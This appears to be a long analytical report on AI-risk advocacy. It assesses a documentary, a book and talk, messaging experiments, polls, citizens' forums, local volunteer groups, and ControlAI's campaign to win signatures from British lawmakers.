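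The film seems intended to draw attention to the AI race more than to prompt any particular action. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* says its best quality is that it "seeks to raise awareness and spark conversation more than to draw conclusions". That may suit viewers who distrust campaigners, but the freeze campaign, whose demand was short enough to fit on a ballot paper, gave worried people more to do.

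Focus Features opened the film in 786 American cinemas on 27 March. It took $1,271,825 in two weeks, according to The Numbers. At $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 people, or roughly a thousandth of the audience for *The Day After*. The average cinema sold fewer than 70 tickets over the three-day opening weekend. Takings fell by 61% the next weekend, although the film was still showing in all 786 cinemas. Universal released it for home viewing on 14 April, and many more people may have seen it that way, but no viewing figures seem to be public.

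Nobody appears to have surveyed viewers before and after the film either, so there is no evidence that it changed their minds. Harris also hopes that it will create common knowledge. A national broadcast could do that in one evening, unlike a two-week run in half-empty cinemas, though a large audience at home might still come to talk about the film with one another.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

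Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. They argue that any company or country that uses present methods to build a superintelligence will lose control of it, and everyone will die. They want governments to agree on an international halt to its development.

The book's title implies that nobody gains from winning the race, because the winner would die too. But that argument persuades only people who believe the danger is close to certain, whereas Harris's account of the race requires only the belief that companies are cutting corners.

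MIRI's leaders spent many years treating public persuasion as a distraction, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies* (slang for ordinary people), an article in Transformer, a publication about AI politics. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, and Soares went on tour with it. In February 2026 its two authors met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. Yet public talk of extinction seems to have faded since 2023. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced an interview with Soares by observing that most people had moved on and started using AI for work, school and children's parties.

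There seems to be no survey of the book's readers. The closest thing is a study of one of Soares's talks, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Soares wrote it with Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who interviewed him on stage. They surveyed the audience at the start and end of an evening in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin put common objections to him for 35, and the audience then asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys.

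Before the talk, these 89 people put the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 50.5% on average, and afterwards at 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by only one.

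The 15 people who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. People, especially newcomers, also felt more confident in their answers afterwards. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity, but a good speaker could make people feel more confident in an hour whether or not he was right.

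The design cannot show much more than this. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their starting estimate of 50% was far above the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. There was no comparison group, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. This change of opinion in one room counts as level 1 on the five-level scale.

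### What the experiments found

Many critics think extinction warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In 2024, two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the idea in three online experiments on 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Each group read five news headlines on one topic, either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

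The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That effect fell just short of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

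This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about newspapers, research funders and governments, whose attention also concerns the critics and whose space, money and time are limited. Readers gave their ratings straight after seeing five headlines, so the ratings don't show what months of coverage would do.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling from each set, so everyone judged each message about three times.

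Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children came close behind, and their scores varied least with the exact wording. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage most with dangers they can relate to their own lives. They say they infer this from research in other fields and have not tested it on AI.

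The method ranks messages against one another, but it cannot show that the top-ranked message would influence anyone. Every respondent saw messages from the same pool, and the researchers did not record what people did afterwards. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to make responsible AI a priority. An independent replication would be useful, though the foundation's preference for popular themes does not make the ranking wrong.

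People can also be poor judges of what moves them. The London School of Economics (LSE 2026) reports that people favoured gentle, polite climate messages when asked which would motivate them. In a test on 350,000 people, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better, as did images of flooding close to home. This weakens any ranking of messages that relies on people's own predictions. But flooding close to home is the kind of concrete danger that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about.

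An experiment that records behaviour avoids part of this problem. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, completed such a trial in March 2026. According to campaigners' summaries, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index only compares one harm with another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

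None of these experiments tested a message about companies racing one another, and there seems to be no 2026 test of one. The closest theme was inequality. People in the American test picked it as least compelling more often than as most compelling, though it did best among those aged 25 to 34. Many people already expect AI's gains to be uneven. A survey of more than 1,400 Californians, reported by the technology news site Futurism, found that 59% expected AI mostly to benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. This belief may not be enough to make people act. The claim that understanding incentives gives people the will to change them is therefore still untested.

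### Concern, priority and action

The results of opinion polls about AI depend heavily on the question. In summer 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked the same 1,509 American adults about two similar fears. Its *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% were concerned about that danger, while its *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025) reports 85%. Both figures include people who were only "somewhat concerned". The shares who were very or extremely concerned were 41% and 58%. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports that confidence in AI that does one task, such as translation, is 51%, and drops when people hear terms like "super intelligence".

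This makes trends hard to read. Some campaigners say concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation's survey of June 2025. Seismic polled about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. But Trippenbach, who works there, and his colleagues cite the same survey, alongside a British government one from 2023, as evidence that concern was "holding steady" at around 60%. Verasight's 69%, collected a few weeks after Seismic's fieldwork, is also hard to reconcile with a fall to 36%. The figures may come from different questions, or one may include people who are only mildly concerned while the other leaves them out. The reported fall is not a safe basis for changing a campaign until someone shows that the same question produced both the 67% and the 36%.

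Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. ranked 16 concerns from American survey data, with misinformation, scams and authoritarian control at the top. He found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. These findings are consistent with the experiments, since people may worry most about society and still act first to protect their own jobs or children.

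The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, reports that Americans who scored high on its test of AI knowledge were more likely than others to call the risks a good reason not to develop expert-level or superhuman AI. The survey does not show that teaching people about AI makes them more concerned, because people who already worry about AI may read more about it.

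The Seismic Foundation's survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), found that the public rated AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll of 15 or more countries in which people ranked AI ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. The two rankings are not directly comparable, because the research company behind the second poll, Public First, surveyed a wider range of countries, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. If AI really has become a higher priority, politicians have more reason to pay attention. The nuclear freeze campaign was popular in 1984 but counted for little because the issue ranked low among people's priorities.

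Action is harder to measure than concern or priority. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) examined how willing Americans were to engage with the science of AI and whether they felt they influenced its development. Willingness is a useful sign, but willing people may not act. The petition signatures in the Social Change Lab trial are better evidence because participants did act, though they signed on a screen moments after reading about AI, with almost no effort. Seismic instead looked for people who already act. One group it identified, the "World Guardians", votes in large numbers, signs petitions and worries about climate change as well as AI. A campaign might do better to find such people than to try to turn indifferent ones into activists.

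### Extinction, or jobs, children and bills?

Campaigners disagree about which danger to put first. Those who lead with extinction can point to the people this message has persuaded. More than 100 British parliamentarians have backed a ControlAI campaign whose statement names extinction. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI". Even Trippenbach and colleagues concede that the 2023 statement attracted more attention than any other such effort. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with it.

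Extinction warnings can also turn an outsider into an organiser. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, told Transformer that he knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* predicting that everyone would die. He now runs the AI Risk Network and another non-profit that explains the danger to ordinary people. His case is weak evidence of how the public would respond, but campaigns need a few committed people as well as many mild supporters.

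The best evidence on the other side is that extinction came last in both the American ranking and, by campaigners' accounts, the British trial, although the two tests used different methods and outcomes. Internet searches show a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit of 2023, then rose in August 2025 after news coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide that his family linked to ChatGPT. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that talk of extinction was not "going to get hundreds of people to show up to a protest". He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, which many residents oppose because of their electricity bills.

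Some people worry that a campaign about jobs and children will win rules only on those issues. The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a broad movement would end up dropping extinction risk. He opposes building any mass movement, even one focused on extinction, because he thinks expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation are the field's best assets and a clumsy campaign could ruin both. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that a scandal about chatbots can lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help prevent catastrophe. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits.

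Warnings about extinction may also attract people who think the risk justifies violence. In April 2026 police arrested a man for allegedly throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home, and he had reportedly written online about existential risk from AI. The campaign group PauseAI, whose online forum he had used, condemned the attack. Transformer's article notes that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. It also reports that two people with no apparent connection to him were arrested over a shooting at Altman's house within two days, so anger at AI executives evidently has other sources.

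The two sides are partly describing different audiences. A legislator in a briefing or a newcomer in a lecture hall has time to hear why an AI might escape control and to raise objections, while someone reading a single sentence in an online survey does not. Leading with extinction is probably more effective when a campaigner has an hour with a decision-maker, and leading with jobs or children when the campaigner can only hand out a leaflet. Nobody has tested the same messages on both groups or tracked whether either strategy led to a law.

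### One message, written twice

The choice of danger is only one part of a message. Here is a demand as a policy specialist might write it:

> Competition between the companies building the most advanced AI discourages them from adequately testing their models for dangerous capabilities before release. We support a law requiring third parties to test these models, and allowing their release only once the risks have been satisfactorily reduced.

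The same demand in plain words might read:

> A few companies are racing to build the most powerful AI. The winner's owners could become enormously rich, but if something goes badly wrong, the rest of us suffer too, including people who never use AI. Each company says it can't slow down while the others keep going. So one rule should require all of them to let outside inspectors test the most powerful AI before release, and to keep it off the market if it isn't safe.

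The second version is more than twice as long, but it tells readers who gains, who bears the risk and what the law should say. It also explains why the rule must bind every company, which "competitive dynamics" conveys only to people who know the phrase. However, the second version is less precise. "The most powerful AI" does not specify which systems the law should cover, and "if it isn't safe" makes testing sound more conclusive than it is, since inspectors can miss dangers they do not know how to look for. Testing before release would also do nothing about accidents during training or inside the company.

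The dispute about framing concerns the phrase "something goes badly wrong". A campaigner could replace it with the death of everyone on earth, or with a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself, and keep the rest of the paragraph, because outside testing might help with either. Job loss is different, because an AI can pass every safety test and still replace an accountant. A campaign that recruits people through fear for their jobs and then asks them to support safety testing is asking for a rule that would not protect them. Safety testing would not address worries about electricity bills either. The messages that score best in the experiments may therefore fit some demands much better than others, and none of the experiments checked whether people still supported a rule once they understood what it would do.

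## Teaching and training neighbours: local groups and citizens' forums on AI

The experiments on messages about AI recorded people's reactions to a few sentences. Volunteers in local groups try to engage people for longer by giving talks, running stalls and coaching residents to lobby politicians. Universities and governments also organise citizens' forums, in which members of the public study AI together before giving their views. Most of the evidence on whether learning about AI changes minds comes from these forums, because local groups rarely measure more than attendance.

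### What a session contains

*Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (Davies, 2026) describes a talk to a branch of the Women's Institute, a British network of women's clubs, in the Gloucestershire village of Randwick. Tim Davies, who was testing materials for public discussions of AI around the world, had an hour with 31 people. They first chose pictures that matched their feelings about AI and explained their choices. He then asked when ChatGPT had appeared. Most guessed between 2010 and 2015, but it was released in November 2022. While they watched, an AI tool wrote a short history of AI and printed it on a receipt printer. After five minutes on possible futures, from human-level AI to a stock market bubble bursting, each table discussed a theme such as work or education.

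Davies had planned for the group to vote on messages to governments and companies, but time ran out. Instead, he asked everyone to write a message on a card, and 15 of the 31 did. The cards show what some of the audience thought at the end, but not whether their views had changed, because he had not asked a comparable question at the start. He suggests 1.5 to 3 hours for such conversations, one or two days for a more structured community assembly, and 30 to 40 hours for a full citizens' assembly with randomly selected members.

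Manchester Metropolitan University (2023) describes an intermediate option of two training days for members of its People's Panel for AI. Each day runs from ten until three with an hour for lunch, so the training takes about eight hours. On the first day, members learn how a model finds patterns in data, what the law says, and how to list a product's possible consequences, including unintended ones. On the second, they practise on examples and hold a mock panel. The organisers ask members how useful they found each day.

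Residents of Oakland, California, brought their own questions about AI to Senior Technology Day at Mills College, part of the city's annual Tech Week, which ended in early October 2026. Students and older residents taught one another at the event, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At the epicenter of AI*. Norman Weekes, an AI literacy educator, explained that police can request people's conversations with chatbots and that chatbots give wrong answers and flatter their users. Assata Olugbala, 81, wanted help removing Google's Gemini assistant from her devices because it kept offering help she had not asked for. Karin Kelly-Givens, 72, who asks a chatbot about her blood tests, wanted to know what she should not tell it. The article includes no attendance figure or measure of what people learned.

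These questions concern personal use more than governance. Olugbala could turn Gemini off on her own phone, but Google would still decide whether to turn it on for everyone else. One participant, Jason Hughes, 73, downloaded ChatGPT and Claude for the first time. An educator might call that a success, but some campaigners would be disappointed.

### Training volunteers to organise and lobby

*Get Involved*, part of an online playbook for volunteers, lists seven kinds of outreach. Holding a sign takes 15 to 30 minutes, and hosting a small discussion or leaving leaflets in public places takes one or two hours. A stall takes half a day and needs a "city lead", who must promise to write a report afterwards. Volunteers may not debate people, endorse candidates or make up statistics. The playbook defines success as making people aware of the issue and collecting their questions so that organisers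 can improve the message.

PauseAI wants governments to halt the development of human-level AI until they have agreed on safety rules. Its website lists tasks for people with five minutes, an hour, five hours or five days a week, and newcomers can attend a welcome meeting. In its guide for local organisers, PauseAI advises them to find a partner, get training from one of more than 70 organisations, and write a plan with goals before doing anything public. National groups, most of them run by volunteers, coach the local ones and can apply for small grants.

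PauseAI US, a separate organisation, advertised for local leaders who could give 5 to 10 hours a week (De Simone, 2025, *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*). The organisation is active in 20 American cities, according to another advertisement, *Local Group Leader*. One leader in each city would give a total of 100 to 200 hours a week, about as much as three to five full-time employees. Leaders recruit volunteers, lobby officials and collect petition signatures. Volunteers and signatures are easy to count, but a signature does not show whether a leader changed someone's mind or found someone who already agreed.

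Torchbearer Community trains citizens to meet their legislators. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and his co-founder Gabriel Alfour started it in 2025 because they thought legislators needed to hear from ordinary people as well as experts, according to the group's *Coordination takes a team*. Its members are outsiders in the sense used here, though its founders are not. Its *Our impact* lists hundreds of lawmakers contacted, dozens of meetings and more than ten community events, and describes a structured training programme as still being built. These figures cover members' activity but not how many politicians took a position afterwards, which is the result that matters most for lobbying.

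*Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a printable guide that refers volunteers to Torchbearer's training, sets out a plan for a 30-minute meeting with a legislator: two minutes for thanks and introductions, five for which experts are worried, seven for the main ideas, eight for solutions, and eight for questions and a specific request. The guide advises volunteers to admit what they don't know, listen more than they talk, and ask for introductions to colleagues. It also advises them not to change their message for different audiences. This helps them stay honest, but they lose any advantage from focusing on the danger that most concerns each listener.

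### Informing people and persuading them

A session informs people if they know or understand more afterwards, and persuades them if they move closer to the organiser's opinion. Sessions often do both. One way to tell which an organiser wants is to ask how they would react to a listener who follows the whole argument about the AI race and concludes that the race is a good thing. An organiser who wants to inform people should be satisfied with that result, but one who wants to persuade them has failed.

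A speaker who wants only to inform can still sway an audience. In Randwick, Davies did not want to leave people frightened, so he tended to mention the fear about each possible future first and the hope second. One participant told him afterwards that this had made AI sound too positive. Some participants also felt that the table discussions, which asked for visions of gradual progress, encouraged them to engage with AI and left little room for rejecting it.

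*Get Involved* has the opposite slant. It tells volunteers to say "I'm not here to convince you", but it begins with the 2023 statement on extinction and quotes nobody who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Volunteers who never argue can still persuade people by choosing which facts to share.

Open persuasion is legitimate in a meeting with a legislator, who expects it, but the facts must still be right. If a legislator objects that experts disagree, *Meeting Cheat Sheet* suggests replying that they disagree only about the size of the risk, and that even the lowest estimate is 10%. The 10% figure is wrong. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, so at least half of them gave 5% or less. A legislator's aide could find the error in minutes, and the volunteer would lose credibility that the rest of the meeting depended on. MIRI's *Take Action*, a page of advice to volunteers,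 puts candour ahead of winning every argument. MIRI also recommends communication that reaches many people, such as a podcast, over private conversations, though podcast listeners can rarely object.

### What happens when people study AI together

The deliberative poll, developed by James Fishkin of Stanford University, is a careful way to measure how discussion changes opinions. Organisers survey a sample of people meant to represent the public. The participants then read briefing materials that outside experts have checked for balance, discuss them in small groups, question specialists and answer the survey again. A control group also answers the survey but does not join the discussions, so the organisers can tell whether opinions changed because of the forum or because of the news.

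Stanford and Meta held such a forum on AI chatbots in 2023, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes their recruitment and views. They met in 166 small groups, and each country had a control group. Participants came out with more positive views of AI, and the change was most notable among people new to the subject, according to *Science and Technology*, a web page of Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that includes Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

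Newcomers at Nate Soares's Harvard talk, by contrast, became more worried. The two results are compatible, since Soares spoke about extinction and the Meta forum dealt with chatbots that people could imagine using. Together they suggest that people who know little about AI change their views most easily, and that what they hear largely determines which way their views shift. Meta had an interest in a favourable result, although Stanford ran the analysis.

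In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, which regulates algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants across the United States and 52 in Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67, but does not report how their opinions changed. The Colorado groups are so small that, if about half of each held some view, a gap of up to 18 percentage points between participants and controls could be chance, compared with 9 points for the national groups. Comparing each person's answers before and after the deliberation can detect smaller changes.

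A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. Six companies took part, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical or financial uses if, for example, users had to approve each action before it became final. It gives no figures for either view. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", so the company took them as support for what it was already doing. Neither Cohere nor Meta announced a change to a product. In the lab's *AI Wearables*, 550 Americans and Indians discussed privacy and devices such as smart glasses, again with Meta as a partner. None of these forums discussed the race between AI companies, so they cannot show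 how the public would judge it after studying it.

Belgium's government organised a citizens' panel on AI during its 2024 presidency of the Council of the European Union. The organisers invited 16,200 people, and from the little over 1,000 who expressed interest they picked 60 whose backgrounds matched the population's. The panel met over three weekends and wrote nine key messages. It discussed these with Belgian and European representatives on 25 May, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. The organisers also recorded the members' attitudes to AI and democracy before and after the panel, but with only 60 people, small changes would mean little.

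The panel had little chance of changing European law because EU governments had given the AI Act its final approval on 21 May, four days earlier. Press Club Brussels Europe's press release *EU Belgian Presidency* reported that the panel had found "some distance" between citizens' concerns and the act's contents. The panel's messages would have been hard to turn into law anyway. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, the company that helped to run the panel, describes them as a general direction, not specific measures for immediate use. Vague messages are easier for 60 people to agree on, but they make it difficult to prove later that a government ignored them.

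Britain's People's Panel on AI was much smaller, with eleven members. Connected by Data, which works to give the public a say over data and AI, ran it in November 2023 and describes it in *People's Panel on AI*. The panel met at the AI Fringe, a series of events around the Bletchley summit. Its members discussed what they heard there and published recommendations, and the organisers commissioned an independent evaluation. But the panel had no official role at the summit, and ministers did not have to respond.

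These forums teach only their own members, a tiny part of the population. In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, Fishkin and colleagues (2025) suggest that press coverage could spread the arguments participants found convincing, and think these arguments should carry some weight with the wider public if the participants are a representative sample of it. They also report an experiment on another subject in which researchers contacted participants again a year later. No comparable follow-up seems to exist for AI, so it is uncertain how long the more positive views in the Meta forum lasted.

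### Who turns up

A local group cannot recruit a representative sample, and its audience may differ from the town in ways that make its results look better than they are. Suppose 400 of a town's 1,000 adults already worry about AI. If 5% of the worried adults and 1% of the others come to a talk, the audience will consist of 20 worried people and 6 others. An organiser who polls the room will find that 77% are worried, compared with 40% of the town.

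Self-selection can also inflate the change. People who attend a talk about AI are probably more curious than their neighbours and more willing to reconsider, so the same talk might not change the minds of people who chose not to come. Self-selection affected even the Belgian panel, since about 15 of every 16 people invited never expressed interest. The organisers could match the panel to the population by characteristics such as age and education, but probably not by curiosity.

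### A check that a small group can run

A group can learn more than its attendance by asking the same three questions before a session, straight after it and a month later. They might be:

1. Does the law here require outside experts to test a powerful AI model before its release?
2. Should it?
3. Have you contacted an elected representative about AI in the past month?

The first measures knowledge, the second opinion and the third action. Attendees can write the same made-up code on each of their answer sheets, so that organisers can match the answers without asking for names. A club that meets monthly, such as a Women's Institute group, can ask the last round of questions at its next meeting.

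Suppose 30 people attend, and these are the answers to the second question:

| | Said yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| Straight after | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| A month later | 12 of the 18 who replied | 67% |

The rise from 15 to 18 could be chance, even though it looks as if the talk persuaded people and the effect grew. Suppose five people switched to yes and two switched away from it. If the talk did nothing and these seven were simply unsure, each was as likely to move one way as the other. Five or more of them would then move to yes in 29 of 128 equally likely outcomes, or about 23% of the time. If nobody switched away, it would take five people switching to yes to bring that chance down to about 3%.

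The figure for a month later is even less reliable, because 12 people did not reply. The codes might show that 11 of the 18 who replied had said yes before the talk. In that case only one more of them says yes now, and the share rose to 67% mainly because supporters were more likely to answer. Support in the whole group could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the missing 12 agree, to 80%, if all of them do.

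News can also change people's minds within a month. A group can allow for this by asking the same questions at a similar club that heard a talk on another subject, such as gardening.

Groups in different towns could also combine their answers. If ten groups of 30 each had the same result, 50 people would have switched to yes and 20 away from it, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. PauseAI US already has enough cities to try this, and the city leads in the *Get Involved* playbook could add the answers to the reports they must write. Combining the groups would not remove self-selection, because all 300 people would still have chosen to come.

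## ControlAI in the British Parliament: briefings, signatures and a bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, goes directly to legislators, whom talks and citizens' forums seldom reach. It had no contacts among British parliamentarians when it began approaching them in December 2024. In September 2026 a Labour MP introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. The government opposes the bill, which is very unlikely to become law.

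### From a cold email to a signature

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, describes the campaign's first months. She briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She first looked for members with a known interest in AI, which was slow. Writing to strangers worked better than she expected. If they did not answer, she wrote again, assuming their inboxes were full. She tried to end each meeting by asking which colleague to see next.

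Around 80 to 85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and had mostly used it for small tasks such as getting ChatGPT to help with a speech. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so hardly anyone has time to study AI. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian who had just heard about the risks assured her that a company's board would stop any system that was too dangerous.

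A briefing lasts 45 minutes. García Martínez begins by showing the lawmaker the 2023 statement on extinction and its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as the company heads. If she opened by claiming that AI could cause human extinction, she would have to prove it, and she has no scientific standing. She then explains what worries the signatories. She replaces terms such as "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" with plain descriptions, and she uses phrases that a lawmaker can repeat to a colleague, such as "AI is grown, not built". (Developers train a model on data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot fully explain what it does.) At the end, she asks only for public support for ControlAI's campaign statement.

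García Martínez judges a meeting by actions such as a signature, because parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that she wasted their time. That is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested this pitch against a different one. The opening asks lawmakers who know little about AI to trust the people on the list, and it leaves out the scientists who think the danger is remote. ControlAI leads with extinction, the theme that did worst in surveys of the public, but the lawmakers have most of an hour to raise objections.

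### What the signatories agreed to

By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

The statement they signed cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Signatories therefore report other people's warning about extinction without having to say they share it. They do assert that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and they ask Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour signatories are thus asking for something their own party put in its 2024 manifesto. The wording is still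 strong for a politician, and García Martínez recalls hearing at the outset that lawmakers would never support wording that strong. But it is milder than the prohibition ControlAI wants, and it did not commit signatories to a ban.

In the first phase, about one in three of the lawmakers who met García Martínez and her colleagues agreed to sign. By May 2026, lgonza and the co-author put the rate at 48.5%, leaving out politicians who already supported the cause or who signed without a meeting. The pitch may have improved with practice. A statement is also easier to sign once a hundred colleagues have signed it, and a lawmaker introduced by a friend is probably easier to persuade than one who answers a stranger's email. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings. At 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so the remaining 47 or so probably came from elsewhere, for example by email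 or from lawmakers who had made up their minds before the meeting.

### Was it fast?

About three of ControlAI's staff worked on the British Parliament for 16 months, which works out to about 48 staff-months and 2.6 signatures per staff-month. Counting ControlAI's whole team of 9 to 15 people lowers the rate to between 0.5 and 0.9, but many of them worked on the media or on other countries.

The forum post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that ControlAI's was among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent history. It gives enough figures to check this for the three most similar campaigns: Zero Hour, which wants a law on climate and nature; the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on European Union membership; and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which wanted binding limits on carbon emissions.

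| Campaign | Signatures | Months | MPs signing per month | Signatures per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 66 | 2.9 | 1.9 to 3.7 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 0.5 to 1.0 |

The last column counts only staff who worked on Parliament, and the ranges reflect uncertainty in the post about how many there were. ControlAI did well for its size, about as well as Zero Hour. But it recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. Its total is high because almost two-thirds of its signatories were peers or members of the devolved legislatures.

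The authors reply that ControlAI's task was harder. When the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Few people had heard of superintelligence in 2024, and the authors knew of only one sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. The Big Ask's signatures were also easier to get, since MPs only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion. These are fair points, but they depend on the authors' own judgement of how novel each cause was and how hard its signatures were to get.

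The post's two writers were not neutral, because both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also commented on a draft, and much of the data on its campaign came from its own staff and reports. The post discloses all this and invites criticism. An outsider can check the signatures, which are public, but has to take the number of meetings, and therefore the 48.5%, on trust. The post ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money, and its most favourable comparisons deserve the most suspicion as support for that recommendation. Of the campaigns compared, only the Big Ask led directly to a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008, and it needed far more staff and about 200,000 letter-writers.

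### What the constituents' emails added

ControlAI also offers the public an online tool for writing to politicians. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. A staff member needed about two briefings per signature. Andrea (2026) of ControlAI counted more than 160,000 messages from over 30,000 people up to January 2026, but that total includes the United States, where most of the group's subscribers live.

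The estimate of 5 to 10 signatures is a guess, because no one can know what an MP would have done without the emails. It may be too low, since García Martínez found that lawmakers take more interest in a subject when it matters to their constituents, and a few letters may have made an MP more willing to accept a briefing. If every email had gone to an MP, each MP would have received about 15 in all, which is not many.

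American political scientists have tested constituent pressure more rigorously, by choosing at random which legislators would experience it. *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Daniel Bergan, 2009) found that an email campaign for a smoke-free workplace law in New Hampshire raised support in a key vote by roughly 20 percentage points. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Richard Cole, 2015) found an effect of about 12 points when constituents telephoned Michigan state legislators about an anti-bullying bill. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) tested information instead of pressure. They polled more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished.

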